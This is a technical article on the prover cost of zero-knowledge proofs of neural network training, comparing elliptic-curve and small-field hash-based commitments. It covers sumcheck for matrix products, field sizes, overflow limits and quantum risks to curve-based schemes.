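# Prover cost of elliptic-curve and small-field hash-based proofs for neural network training

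## What is proved about a training step, and how its cost is counted

A proof of training is a cryptographic certificate that a neural network's weights were produced by running a declared procedure on declared data. The party that trained the network, called the prover, computes the certificate. Anyone else can act as the verifier and check it without seeing the weights or the data. Checking takes a small fraction of the computation needed to repeat the training, but producing the proof takes far more computing time than the training itself. How much more depends partly on the underlying cryptography. Some proof systems rely on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer would break, while others need only hash functions, which cryptographers expect to withstand such a computer.

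*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes proofs of training from proofs of testing, which show that a reported accuracy is genuine, and proofs of inference, which show that an output came from the stated model. Training is harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, carries state from one step to the next, often uses randomness, and involves orders of magnitude more computation (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey).

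The natural unit of cost is the gradient step, which consists of one forward pass, one backward pass and one weight update on a single batch of data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) requires the proof of each step to establish that the batch came from a dataset the trainer fixed in advance, that the loss and gradients followed the declared program within agreed approximation bounds, and that the optimizer moved correctly from its old state to its new one. Each proof also contains fingerprints of the state before and after the step. Matching fingerprints link consecutive proofs into a chain, which further proofs can compress into a single certificate. The cost of proving a run is therefore approximately the cost of proving one step times the number of steps.

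Some certificates take less computation than a proof of each training step, but they establish less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes an audit that shows a finished model reaches a claimed objective on inputs chosen by the auditor. The computation it needs does not grow with the length of training, but it does not show how the weights were produced. A step proof is also limited, because it shows that the arithmetic was done correctly, not that the model is good. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, warn that a provider can keep a model's declared architecture and parameter count but choose weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model, and the proof will still verify.

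### One linear layer

Most of the arithmetic in a large network happens in its linear layers, so one such layer is a good model of the whole. Let X be the layer's input, a matrix with b rows (one for each example or token in the batch) and m columns. Let W be the weight matrix, with m rows and n columns. The forward pass computes

Y = XW, or entry by entry, Y_ij = Σ_k X_ik W_kj.

The rest of the network turns Y into the loss L, a single number that training tries to reduce. The backward pass arrives at this layer with the matrix dY, whose entries are the derivatives ∂L/∂Y_ij. It needs two further matrices. The weight W_kj influences the loss only through column j of Y, where each Y_ij changes by X_ik for every unit of change in W_kj. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to W_kj is Σ_i X_ik dY_ij, and collecting all of these gives

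dW = Xᵀ·dY.

The same reasoning for an input entry X_ik gives Σ_j dY_ij W_kj, or

dX = dY·Wᵀ.

The layer below uses dX as its own dY to continue the backward pass. The update then sets the weights to W′ = W − η·dW, where η is the learning rate. Optimizers such as Adam also keep running averages, which adds work for every weight but no matrix products.

All three products take b·m·n multiplications, so the matrix work of a full step is about three times that of the forward pass. For a batch of 2,048 tokens and a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, each product needs about 34 billion multiplications, and the three together need about 103 billion. The matrices X, Y, dX, dY, W, dW and W′ hold only about 84 million numbers between them, so there are some 1,200 multiplications for every number stored. Matrix products can be proved by a method whose work grows with the size of the matrices rather than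 the number of multiplications, which gives it a large advantage from the start.

Much of the published work proves low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) instead of full training. LoRA freezes the large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it. A LoRA step does not compute dW = Xᵀ·dY for W, but it still computes dX = dY·Wᵀ and adds small products for the thin matrices. Its prover cost therefore differs from that of a full gradient step on the same model.

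### From real numbers to a proof

Proof systems work over a finite field rather than on floating-point numbers. A finite field is a finite set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) always give another member of the set. One example is the whole numbers from 0 to 100, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by 101. In this field, 60 + 70 is 29, and 100 acts as −1. Division is exact, but its result has nothing to do with size. For example, 7 divided by 2 is 54, because 2 × 54 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 7. Proof systems use much larger fields, but these also lack any notion of rounding or of one number being larger than another, both of which neural networks need.

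To convert to fixed point, the trainer multiplies every real number by a fixed scale and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale of 256, 0.75 becomes 192 and −1.5 becomes −384. Their product, −73,728, has been scaled twice, so dividing it by 256 gives −288, which represents −1.125. Most products do not divide evenly by the scale, so the prover has to supply a quotient and a remainder as extra values, and prove that they fit the product and that the remainder lies between 0 and 255. In a matrix product, this rescaling can be done once per entry, after the entry's whole sum is complete.

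The proof therefore covers a fixed-point version of the step, but trainers usually run it in 16-bit floating point. Either training must use the fixed-point format, or the verifier must accept a small discrepancy between the computation that ran and the one proved. Xia and colleagues list it as an open question whether formats that suit proofs preserve accuracy in training as well as in inference.

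The witness is the full set of values the proof must account for: weights, activations, gradients, and helper values, such as remainders, needed only for the proof. Ordinary training can discard an activation once the backward pass has used it, but the prover needs it again and must either store or recompute it. This is one reason memory matters as much as time.

The verifier receives commitments to the witness instead of the witness itself. Each commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes a large tensor, so the prover cannot change the numbers later. The commitments used here are polynomial commitments, which treat the tensor as a polynomial. For example, a table with the four entries 3, 5, 2 and 7 matches the polynomial f(x, y) = 3 + 2y − x + 3xy, which takes those values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The polynomial can also be evaluated at other points, such as (4,2), where it equals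 27. An opening is a proof that the committed table, read as a polynomial, has a stated value at a stated point. If a cheating prover changes the 7 to an 8, the value at (4,2) becomes 35. Over a large field, two different tables give the same value at only a tiny share of points, so checking a single random point is very likely to expose the change.

Additions and multiplications translate directly into field operations, but the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the exponential inside softmax do not. The prover handles these with a lookup argument. It writes all valid input-output pairs into a fixed table, then proves that every pair in the witness appears there. The range check on remainders works the same way, with a table of the numbers from 0 to 255. The prover's work for a lookup argument grows with both the number of lookups and the size of the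 table.

### Two choices behind "SNARK" and "STARK"

The terms SNARK and STARK, often contrasted in discussions of quantum safety, conflate two design choices that are better considered separately. A SNARK is a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, and a STARK is a scalable transparent argument of knowledge, where "transparent" means that the setup involves no secret. In loose usage, "SNARK" suggests elliptic curves and "STARK" suggests hashes.

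One choice is the interactive part, in which the verifier sends random challenges and the prover answers them. In practice the prover usually derives the challenges by hashing the exchange so far, so no live exchange is needed. Most provers for large models use sumcheck, a protocol that reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about one random point. STARKs typically use an execution trace, which is a table with one row for each step of the computation, along with rules that tie each row to the next.

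The other choice is the commitment scheme. Curve-based schemes such as KZG and Hyrax compute the fingerprint as a multi-scalar multiplication (MSM), a sum of many fixed curve points, each multiplied by an entry of the tensor. Hash-based schemes first encode the tensor with an error-correcting code, so that changing any entry changes much of the encoded data. They then hash the encoded data in pairs, and the resulting hashes in pairs, until a single root hash remains.

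The proof of the forward pass in *zkLLMPoT* combines sumcheck with a commitment to the weights. The prover starts from a claim about a layer's output at one point. Sumcheck converts it into two claims, one about the layer's input and one about its weights, each at one point. The input claim becomes the output claim of the layer below, and the procedure repeats. The weight claims accumulate and can be settled only by opening the commitment, because the verifier does not have the weights. The layer-by-layer procedure is the same whether the commitment uses an elliptic curve or a hash tree.

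Xia and colleagues describe the interactive part and the commitment as "largely independent choices". They ran one sumcheck-based prover, Expander, on the same transformer block with two curve-based commitments (Hyrax and KZG) and a hash-based one (Orion). The choices are not fully independent, because a curve-based commitment requires the whole proof to use a field that matches its curve, with elements of roughly 256 bits, whereas a hash-based commitment also works over small fields. In the Expander runs, the field changed along with the commitment, so the results do not isolate the commitment's effect.

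### Why the commitment decides quantum safety

Curve-based commitments are secure only while nobody can feasibly solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the multiplier given a curve point and a multiple of it. Shor's quantum algorithm solves this problem efficiently. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimate that for Bitcoin's 256-bit curve it would take minutes on a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits. They withheld their circuits, but Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, has since published a design that needs similar resources. Larger curves would not solve the problem, according to the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2024). KZG is especially exposed because its public parameters derive from a secret number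 that the setup participants are supposed to destroy. One quantum computation would recover this secret, after which an ordinary computer could forge openings indefinitely. Known quantum attacks gain much less against hash functions, and longer hashes compensate. Xia and colleagues call hash-based systems "plausibly post-quantum", and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

A second reason for concern, which does not involve quantum computers, emerged in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithm, but an NSA advisory from the same week lists pairing-based cryptography, which includes KZG, among the items that organizations should look for in their systems.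 In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", though this is not an official finding. He counts BLS12-381, a pairing curve that several provers for large models use, among the curves of about that size. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that US agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat".

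A trainer who can compute discrete logarithms can forge a proof of training by opening an old commitment to show weights that were never in it. A proof that a verifier checked before such attacks existed remains good evidence, but any later proof that builds on the same commitment does not. This matters for training records that an auditor may consult years later.

### What to measure

Prover time runs from witness generation to the finished proof of one step. Peak memory is the most the prover uses at any moment, measured separately on the GPU and the host machine, and it determines whether a proof is possible at all on given hardware. One-off setup covers work that many proofs can share, such as generating keys and committing to weights that never change. LoRA does not change the large matrices, so one commitment to them serves every step. Full training changes every weight at every step,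 so the commitment to the updated weights W′ counts toward prover time.

The overhead ratio is the time to prove a computation divided by the time to run it normally on stated hardware. Xia and colleagues' baseline is the same computation run in 16-bit floating point with PyTorch on the same GPU. The choice of baseline can change the ratio a lot. A CPU prover has a much lower ratio when compared with training on the same CPU than with training on a modern GPU, which is what a developer would actually use. If a setup time S is spread over N steps, the full ratio is (prover time per step + S/N) divided by the normal time of a step.

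Comparisons also need a common security level. A level of 128 bits means that a successful forgery should take about 2¹²⁸ operations. Hash-based provers can trade security for speed directly, because the verifier tests the encoded data at a limited number of random places. Fewer tests reduce the prover's work but give a false proof a better chance of passing. Published systems differ in security level, field and number format, so Xia and colleagues compare cost shares and trends across provers rather than absolute times.

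Quantum safety therefore narrows the gap if the hash-based prover has a lower overhead ratio than the elliptic-curve prover at equal security and on the same hardware, and widens it if the ratio is higher. For the same gradient step, the normal running time is identical in both ratios and cancels out, so it is enough to compare the two prover times, provided that both proofs fit in memory.

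## Proving a matrix multiplication

An estimate of the prover time for a gradient step begins with a single matrix product C = AB, where A, B and C are n × n matrices of field elements. Each entry of C is a sum of n products, C_ij = Σ_k A_ik·B_kj, so the schoolbook method performs n³ multiplications. The prover commits to A, B and C and must then convince the verifier that C = AB. It can write out all n³ products, or it can use a randomized test (Freivalds' check or Thaler's sumcheck) that requires work proportional to only n².

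### Writing out every product

General-purpose proof systems take a computation as either a list of small equations, called constraints, or the rows of an execution trace. Translating a matrix multiplication directly gives every product A_ik·B_kj its own constraint or row. In a trace, each row holds the two factors and a running total, and the next row's total must equal the current total plus the next row's product.

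Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in a trace with one row per product takes 4,096³ rows, or about 6.9 × 10¹⁰. At 4 bytes per number, the two factors and the running total in each row add up to about 825 GB, while the two input matrices and their product take up 0.2 GB. The encoding step of a hash-based commitment typically at least doubles the size of the trace. *zkVC* (2025) identifies matrix multiplication as an operation with especially large proof overhead. Its example, a 49 by 320 matrix times a 320 by 512 matrix, is small for a language model but requires 8 million products.

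### Freivalds' random-vector check

In 1979 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper test, which Georgetown University's *Lecture 5* uses as a point of comparison. The verifier picks a vector r of n random field elements and checks whether

A(Br) = Cr.

Because Br is a vector, neither side involves a product of two matrices. The test needs three matrix-vector products, or 3n² multiplications.

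Suppose C is wrong, so that D = C − AB has a nonzero entry in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is Σ_k D_ik·r_k. Whatever the other random numbers are, exactly one value of r_j makes this sum zero. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most one divided by the size of the field.

Freivalds' check requires no work from the prover beyond computing C, but the verifier needs all three matrices, and in a proof of training it has only commitments to them. The prover could run the check inside a proof, using about 3n² constraints instead of n³. Sumcheck requires prover work of the same order and leaves the verifier only a few openings to check.

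### Sumcheck on multilinear extensions

Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, gave a protocol specifically for matrix products. It treats each matrix as a polynomial, in the same way as the polynomial commitments described above. Suppose n = 2^ℓ, adding rows and columns of zeros if necessary, and write each row or column number as ℓ bits. For a row number i and a point u with ℓ coordinates in the field, define the weight

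eq(u, i) = Π_t (u_t·i_t + (1 − u_t)(1 − i_t)).

When u is itself a string of bits, this weight is 1 if u = i and 0 otherwise. The multilinear extension of A is

Ã(u, w) = Σ_i Σ_k eq(u, i)·eq(w, k)·A_ik.

The multilinear extension of A is the polynomial in u and w that equals A_ik when u and w are the bits of i and k, and in which no variable has a degree above one. According to lecture slides from Georgetown University, every table has exactly one such extension, and evaluating it at a point takes time proportional to the size of the table.

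The protocol relies on the identity

C̃(u, v) = Σ_w Ã(u, w)·B̃(w, v),

where w runs over all n strings of ℓ bits. When u and v are bits, this is just the definition of the matrix product. Both sides are multilinear in u and v, and only one multilinear polynomial can take those values, so they agree at every other point too.

Freivalds' idea is still present here. The numbers B̃(w, v) are the entries of B multiplied by a vector, but the vector consists of the weights eq(v, ·) instead of n independent random numbers. The weights eq(u, ·) compress A from the left in the same way. The statement about n² entries of C becomes a statement about a single sum of n products, which sumcheck then reduces further:

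1. The prover commits to A, B and C. This has to come first, because a prover who knew the random points in advance could choose a false C to fit them.
2. The verifier picks random u and v, and the prover opens C to show the value c = C̃(u, v).
3. The prover computes two tables of n numbers each, Ã(u, w) and B̃(w, v) for every bit string w.
4. The prover replaces the first bit of w with a variable t, sums the products over the remaining bits, and sends the result as a polynomial g(t). Both factors have degree one in t, so g has degree two and three numbers describe it. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = c and replies with a random number r₁. The new claim is g(r₁).
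5. The prover halves both tables. Two entries a₀ and a₁ that differ only in the first bit of w become the single entry (1 − r₁)a₀ + r₁a₁.
6. The two parties repeat steps 4 and 5 for each remaining bit. After ℓ rounds, each table has shrunk to one number. The verifier checks that their product equals the last claim, and the prover opens A and B to show that the two numbers are correct.

### A 2 × 2 example

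This example uses whole numbers modulo 101. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Then C = AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The rows and columns are each numbered with a single bit, so there is only one round.

The verifier picks u = 3 and v = 5. The weights on the two rows of C are 1 − 3 = −2 and 3, and the weights on its columns are 1 − 5 = −4 and 5. The prover opens C at this point:

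C̃(3, 5) = −2·(−4·19 + 5·22) + 3·(−4·43 + 5·50) = −68 + 234 = 166,

which is 65 modulo 101. The same weights turn A into the table (7, 8) and B into the table (10, 12). As polynomials, these are Ã(3, w) = 7 + w and B̃(w, 5) = 10 + 2w. The prover sends their product,

g(w) = 70 + 24w + 2w².

The verifier computes g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166 ≡ 65 (mod 101), which matches the opening of C. It then picks r = 4 and computes g(4) = 198 ≡ 97 (mod 101). The prover opens A and B to show that Ã(3, 4) = 11 and B̃(4, 5) = 18. Their product is also 198, so the verifier accepts.

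Suppose the prover has committed to a false C whose last entry is 51 instead of 50. That entry has weight 3·5 = 15, so the opening gives 65 + 15 = 80. If the prover sends the correct polynomial, its values at 0 and 1 add up to 65, so the verifier rejects immediately. The prover can instead send 70 + 39w + 2w², whose values at 0 and 1 are 70 and 111. These add up to 181, which is 80 modulo 101, so this message passes. But at r = 4 the altered polynomial equals 258, or 56, while the openings of A and B still give 97, so the verifier rejects.

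The altered polynomial differs from the correct one by 15w, so this cheater would have escaped detection only if the verifier had picked r = 0. A different altered polynomial could do little better, since two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points. The false C would also have gone unnoticed if u or v had been zero. Altogether, a cheater's chance of success is about 4% in this tiny field. For n = 4,096, it is at most 48 divided by the number of elements the verifier draws from, which is why real provers use a very large field for the random challenges.

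### The work at n = 4,096

Building the two tables takes one pass over A and one over B, and opening C at (u, v) requires a pass over C to evaluate it. The three matrices have 3 × 4,096², or about 5 × 10⁷, entries, and each entry takes about one multiplication once the weights are computed. The twelve rounds that follow add only about 20,000 multiplications, because the tables start with 4,096 entries and halve each round.

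| Method | Size of the proved computation | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| All products written out | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ constraints or rows | a general-purpose proof |
| Freivalds' check | 5 × 10⁷ multiplications | all three matrices |
| Sumcheck | 5 × 10⁷ multiplications | 36 field elements and three openings |

Sumcheck therefore reduces the work by a factor of about 1,400. Worldcoin's *Matrix Multiplication Layer*, a page of prover documentation, splits the work the same way, into a preprocessing pass over the two input matrices and a sumcheck in which each round takes less work than the last.

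The prover still has to know C. If T(n) is the time an ordinary algorithm takes to multiply the matrices, Thaler's prover needs T(n) + O(n²) time, and it can use whatever algorithm is fastest. The n³ multiplications still happen, but as ordinary computation outside the proof. A more general protocol in the same paper runs over a circuit containing every product, and its prover took up to ten times as long as a program that only evaluated the circuit.

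Timings in the slides from Georgetown University follow the predicted pattern. At n = 1,024, a naive multiplication took 2.17 seconds and the proof added 0.03 seconds, or 1.4%. At n = 2,048, the figures were 18.23 and 0.13 seconds, or 0.7%. Extrapolating to n = 4,096 gives about two and a half minutes for the multiplication and half a second for the proof. These percentages are not overhead ratios for training, because a tuned GPU library multiplies matrices far faster than a naive program. They also exclude the time needed for commitments and openings.

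The same count explains why a literal STARK trace, with one row per product, is a poor baseline for hash-based proofs. Comparing such a trace with a curve-based sumcheck prover gives the hash-based side over a thousand times more work, and none of the extra work comes from hashing. A fairer comparison uses sumcheck on both sides. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a hash-based prover for language models that works over a 31-bit field and proves its matrix products with Thaler's method. A trace-based prover can also avoid n³ rows by committing to the matrices, deriving the random vector r from the commitments, and using the trace only for Freivalds' three matrix-vector products.

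### Building the tables faster

The rounds take little computation, so almost all of the sumcheck prover's work goes into building the tables. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues try to speed up this step in a curve-based prover for the small language model GPT-2. The usual method halves each column of the matrix repeatedly, as in step 5 above, and needs two multiplications for every entry, including the zeros added as padding. Padding a 3,072 by 768 matrix from GPT-2 to 4,096 by 1,024 increases the number of entries by 78%.

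Their method splits the bits of each row number into two halves, so every weight eq(u, i) is the product of two smaller weights. With 4,096 rows, each column splits into 64 groups of 64 entries, and the same 64 weights apply within every group. The prover multiplies the entries by these weights, adds up each group, and combines the 64 group totals. This roughly halves the number of multiplications, and the prover can also skip the padding.

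The larger saving comes from the small size of the entries. Qu and colleagues round every number to 16 bits, so each weight has only about 65,000 possible multiples. The prover calculates them all in advance by repeated addition, and each matrix entry then needs a table read and an addition instead of a multiplication. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this takes about 21 million additions (4 million to prepare the multiples and 17 million to use them) and a few hundred thousand multiplications. The usual method takes 34 million multiplications and 17 million additions.

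On a single CPU thread, the time to prove the product of a 32 by 768 matrix and a 768 by 3,072 matrix fell from 0.25 to 0.037 seconds. The time for all the weight-matrix products in GPT-2 fell from 9.8 to 1.5 seconds. Qu and colleagues also stack several products into one larger sumcheck, so parallel threads spend less time waiting for one another.

The gain may be smaller in other settings. It depends on multiplication taking several times as much computation as addition, as it does in the roughly 256-bit field of *zkGPT*, and the difference is smaller in small fields. It also depends on entries having few bits. A gradient that needed 24 bits would require 256 times as many prepared multiples, unless the prover split it into shorter pieces.

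### Very large and sparse matrices

*DualMatrix* (Cong, Yuen and Yiu, 2025) presents a curve-based proof system only for matrix products. If the three matrices have N nonzero entries between them, the prover performs O(N + n) field multiplications and O(n) curve operations (exponentiations and pairings), which are much slower. Zero entries add no work, which matters for sparse matrices.

In one test, the two matrices were 32,768 by 32,768, each with about a billion nonzero entries. The naive method would need some 32 trillion multiplications. The prover took 150.84 seconds and the verifier 0.56 seconds. In another test, the same number of nonzero entries was spread over matrices of a million by a million, and the prover took 1,384.45 seconds and the verifier 0.67 seconds. The prover took about nine times as long in the second test, which suggests that the curve operations, whose number grows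 with the matrix dimension n, account for much of its time. Sparse data may also be slower to read from memory.

These results confirm that proofs can handle products far larger than those in a typical layer. They are less useful for estimating the prover time for a gradient step. The number of curve operations is too small to cover an ordinary curve commitment to every entry, so the reported prover time probably excludes committing to the matrices. DualMatrix also depends on pairings, so it is not quantum-safe.

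### Three products from the same tensors

The three products of a linear layer in a gradient step share matrices. Transposing a matrix just swaps the two arguments of its extension, so the prover doesn't need to commit to Xᵀ and Wᵀ separately. It commits to six matrices and runs three sumchecks over them.

| Product | Identity | Matrices to open |
|---|---|---|
| Y = XW | Ỹ(u, v) = Σ_k X̃(u, k)·W̃(k, v) | Y, X, W |
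| dW = Xᵀ·dY | dW̃(u, v) = Σ_i X̃(i, u)·dỸ(i, v) | dW, X, dY |
| dX = dY·Wᵀ | dX̃(u, v) = Σ_j dỸ(u, j)·W̃(v, j) | dX, dY, W |

For the layer described earlier, with its 103 billion multiplications, the three sumchecks together involve about 101 million matrix entries.

X, W and dY each have to be opened at two different points. The prover can merge two such claims with another sumcheck. If the claims are X̃(p) = a and X̃(q) = b, the verifier picks a random number ρ, and the prover shows that

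a + ρb = Σ_x (eq(p, x) + ρ·eq(q, x))·X(x),

where x runs over all positions in X. This sumcheck ends with a claim about X̃ at a single new point, so one opening is enough. It takes additional passes over X, but no additional commitment.

The weight update is simpler to prove because W′ = W − η·dW involves no product of matrices. The same equation holds between the extensions at every point, so the verifier can check it at one random point. Rounding η·dW to fixed point still adds a remainder and a range check for every weight. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies matrix sumchecks and lookup arguments to the forward pass, backward pass and update of LoRA fine-tuning, for models with up to 13 billion parameters.

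### Where the remaining cost lies

Thaler (2025), in *Sum-check Is All You Need*, divides a prover's work into committing to data and proving that the committed data is well-formed. With sumcheck, the second task takes little computation for a matrix product, but the prover must still commit to every entry it has not already committed to, and later open the commitments. Rescaling the result adds about 17 million range checks for a single product at n = 4,096. Activation functions and softmax add further lookups.

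In *Sable*, Solberg's prover commits to about 6 × 10¹¹ field elements and performs 7 × 10¹¹ lookups to prove a sequence of 16,384 tokens through an entire model with 32 billion parameters. The linear layers alone contain roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, one per parameter per token, which is hundreds of times the number of committed elements.

The timings for *zkGPT* point the same way. On one thread and without the main optimizations, Qu and colleagues needed 319.6 seconds to prove GPT-2, of which the weight-matrix products account for at most 9.8 seconds, or 3%. In the optimized version with 32 threads, the total was 21.8 seconds:

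| Part of the proof | Time |
|---|---|
| Lookups | 12.1 s |
| Sumchecks for the layers | 5.7 s |
| Sumchecks that merge claims | 3.2 s |
| Commitment to intermediate values | 0.8 s |

The figure for commitments is small partly because *zkGPT* commits to the fixed weights in advance, which is not possible in full training.

Xia and colleagues found that in larger provers, the division of proving time depends on the system and the input length. When the curve-based prover VeriLoRA proved one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, openings took 46.7% of the time with 64 tokens and 26.1% with 2,048, while lookups took between 27% and 39%. In zkLLM, a curve-based prover for inference that uses Thaler's matrix protocol, recomputing the model's values in field arithmetic took the most time with 2,048 tokens, at 44%. In Expander, by contrast, the chained sumchecks took 80–85% of the time on a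 transformer block, and commitment and opening together took no more than 5.5%, whether the commitment used curves or hashes. Faster field arithmetic would therefore speed up such a prover far more than a faster commitment would.

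## Choosing a number field that fits the weights, sums and gradients

The prover's passes over the matrices take longer when field elements are larger or slower to multiply. In a curve-based commitment, the curve determines the field, but designers of hash-based provers can choose it, and over the past five years they have moved to fields of 64 bits or fewer. *The Small-Field Turn in Succinct Proofs* (Skatharoudis, 2026) describes this move as a trade-off in which arithmetic becomes faster, but the prover has to do extra work to restore the security that a small field lacks and to simulate the operations that do not fit in it. A gradient step requires both kinds of extra work.

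### The fields and the cost of one multiplication

| Field | Modulus | Size of an element |
|---|---|---|
| BN254 scalars | a 254-bit prime | 32 bytes |
| BLS12-381 scalars | a 255-bit prime | 32 bytes |
| Goldilocks | 2⁶⁴ − 2³² + 1 | 8 bytes |
| BabyBear | 2³¹ − 2²⁷ + 1 | 4 bytes |
| KoalaBear | 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1 | 4 bytes |
| Mersenne31 | 2³¹ − 1 | 4 bytes |
| Binary towers | none (strings of 1, 2, 4, … 128 bits) | 1 bit to 16 bytes |

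The scalars of the elliptic curves BN254 and BLS12-381 are the numbers that multiply curve points in an MSM. Each scalar fills eight of a GPU's 32-bit words. Multiplying two scalars by the schoolbook method takes 64 word products, and reducing the result modulo the prime takes about as many again. A 31-bit element needs one word product and a short reduction. The reduction is especially simple in Mersenne31 because 2³¹ equals 1 modulo the prime, so the processor adds the upper half of the product to the lower half.

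Measured CPU times are less regular than these counts. Ulvetanna's *Binary Tower Efficiency*, an undated slide deck from the developer of a binary-field prover, gives timings for a single thread of a laptop CPU. In *TIL*, the blogger alinush timed BLS12-381 scalar arithmetic using hand-tuned assembly code. A participant in the forum thread *Verifying polynomial constraints with FRI* timed arithmetic modulo a 61-bit prime, and the result is a rough guide to the speed of Goldilocks. The "extensions" in the table are larger fields in which each element is built from several small-field elements. The prover needs them for random challenges.

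| Field | CPU time per multiplication | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 61-bit prime | 0.9–1.3 ns | *Verifying polynomial constraints with FRI* |
| Goldilocks, degree-2 extension | 3.5 ns | Ulvetanna |
| BLS12-381 scalars | 9.5 ns | alinush |
| Binary tower, 128 bits | 31–71 ns | Ulvetanna |
| BabyBear, degree-4 extension | 55 ns | Ulvetanna |
| BN254 scalars | 59 ns | Ulvetanna |

The two curve fields have elements of the same length and need the same number of word products, so the sixfold gap between them must come mostly from the software and test conditions. The BabyBear figure also seems to reflect its library. A degree-4 multiplication takes 16 base-field multiplications at about 3.5 ns each, which is slower than multiplication in the 61-bit prime field. The table illustrates what Skatharoudis calls the area's sharpest empirical gap, the lack of a controlled comparison across fields.

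GPU measurements favour small fields more clearly. When Xia and colleagues multiplied long lists of numbers entry by entry on an A100 GPU, memory bandwidth limited the speed in both a 31-bit and a 254-bit field. Each multiplication reads two elements and writes one, so their bandwidth figures imply roughly 110 billion multiplications per second in the small field and 12 billion in the large one, a ratio of nine, which is close to the ratio of element sizes. In the low-degree sumcheck they tested, however, the rate at which the GPU issues integer instructions limited the speed, so the number of word products also matters. Multiplication in a large field needs many of them, and *ZKProphet* (2025) reports a latency of 2,656 GPU cycles for a multiplication, compared with 244 for an addition.

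Solberg measured 371 billion degree-4 KoalaBear multiplications per second on a newer card, the RTX PRO 6000. An earlier version of the code reached 255 billion. The gain came from adding four word products before reducing the sum, which works because the sum of four products of 31-bit numbers fits in 64 bits.

### The overflow test

A prover represents signed numbers by using the lower half of the field for zero and positive values and the upper half for negative ones. In Mersenne31, this covers every whole number from −1,073,741,823 to 1,073,741,823. A sum outside this range wraps around, so a true total of 2,147,483,650 becomes 3, and the proof still verifies with 3 as the total.

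A sum is safe if the number of terms times the largest possible product is at most (p − 1)/2, where p is the modulus. Signed 8-bit numbers between −127 and 127 have products of up to 16,129, and signed 16-bit numbers between −32,767 and 32,767 have products of up to about 1.07 billion. This gives the following limits on the number of terms:

| Field | 8-bit × 8-bit | 8-bit × 16-bit | 16-bit × 16-bit |
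|---|---|---|---|
| BabyBear | 62,411 | 241 | 0 |
| KoalaBear | 66,052 | 256 | 0 |
| Mersenne31 | 66,572 | 258 | 1 |
| Goldilocks | 5.7 × 10¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10¹² | 8.6 × 10⁹ |

The curve fields have no practical limit.

The test has to assume the worst case. Real sums are usually much smaller because positive and negative products cancel, but a proof that relied on cancellation would let a dishonest trainer construct a sum that wraps around the field's modulus.

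In the linear layer described earlier, Y = XW sums over the m inputs and dX = dY·Wᵀ sums over the n outputs. With 8-bit entries, both sums fit in a 31-bit field. The longest sum in Qwen2.5-32B, the main model in Solberg's tests, has 27,648 terms. Solberg limits exact sums to 2¹⁵ terms, which keeps them below 2²⁹ and leaves room for the numbers that rounding adds.

The weight gradient dW = Xᵀ·dY sums over every token in the batch, so its worst-case size grows with the batch. A batch of 2,048 tokens stays within the Mersenne31 limit, but pretraining batches for large language models often contain millions. With 4,194,304 tokens, the worst case is 63 times the limit. Gradients also vary in size more than activations do, so a trainer may want 16 bits for them. The sum can then overflow after 258 tokens, even with 8-bit activations.

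### Rescaling, limbs and partial sums

Rescaling a large total in a small field requires a range check on the quotient as well as the remainder. Modulo 101, dividing 10 by 4 should give quotient 2 and remainder 2. But 4 × 27 + 3 = 111, which is also 10 modulo 101, so a check on the remainder alone would accept the false quotient 27 with remainder 3. Restricting the quotient to 0 through 24 prevents this, because four times the quotient plus the remainder is then at most 99, which is below the modulus.

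In Solberg's prover, each rescaled value requires one committed element and two lookups. Y, dX and dW together have about 34 million entries for the 4,096 by 4,096 layer with 2,048 tokens, so rescaling each entry once requires about 34 million committed elements and 67 million lookups.

When the individual numbers are too long, the prover can split them into limbs. Most signed 16-bit numbers can be written as 256h + l, with both h and l between −127 and 127. For example, 1,000 is 256 × 4 − 24. The product of two such numbers is

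(256h + l)(256h′ + l′) = 65,536·hh′ + 256·(hl′ + lh′) + ll′,

so one 16-bit matrix product becomes four 8-bit ones. Sumcheck makes the additional products fairly cheap. The larger cost is committing to twice as many elements, range-checking each limb, and carrying several totals per output until rescaling combines them.

Solberg estimated how much higher precision in the attention layers would slow the inference prover. Keeping attention probabilities to 16 bits requires two limbs per probability and multiplies the proving time by 1.15 for 4,096 tokens and by 1.35 for 16,384. Raising the queries and keys from 8 to 12 bits means rescaling every attention score, which multiplies the time by 1.30 and 1.68 at the same two lengths. These estimates come from a cost model, not a working prover.

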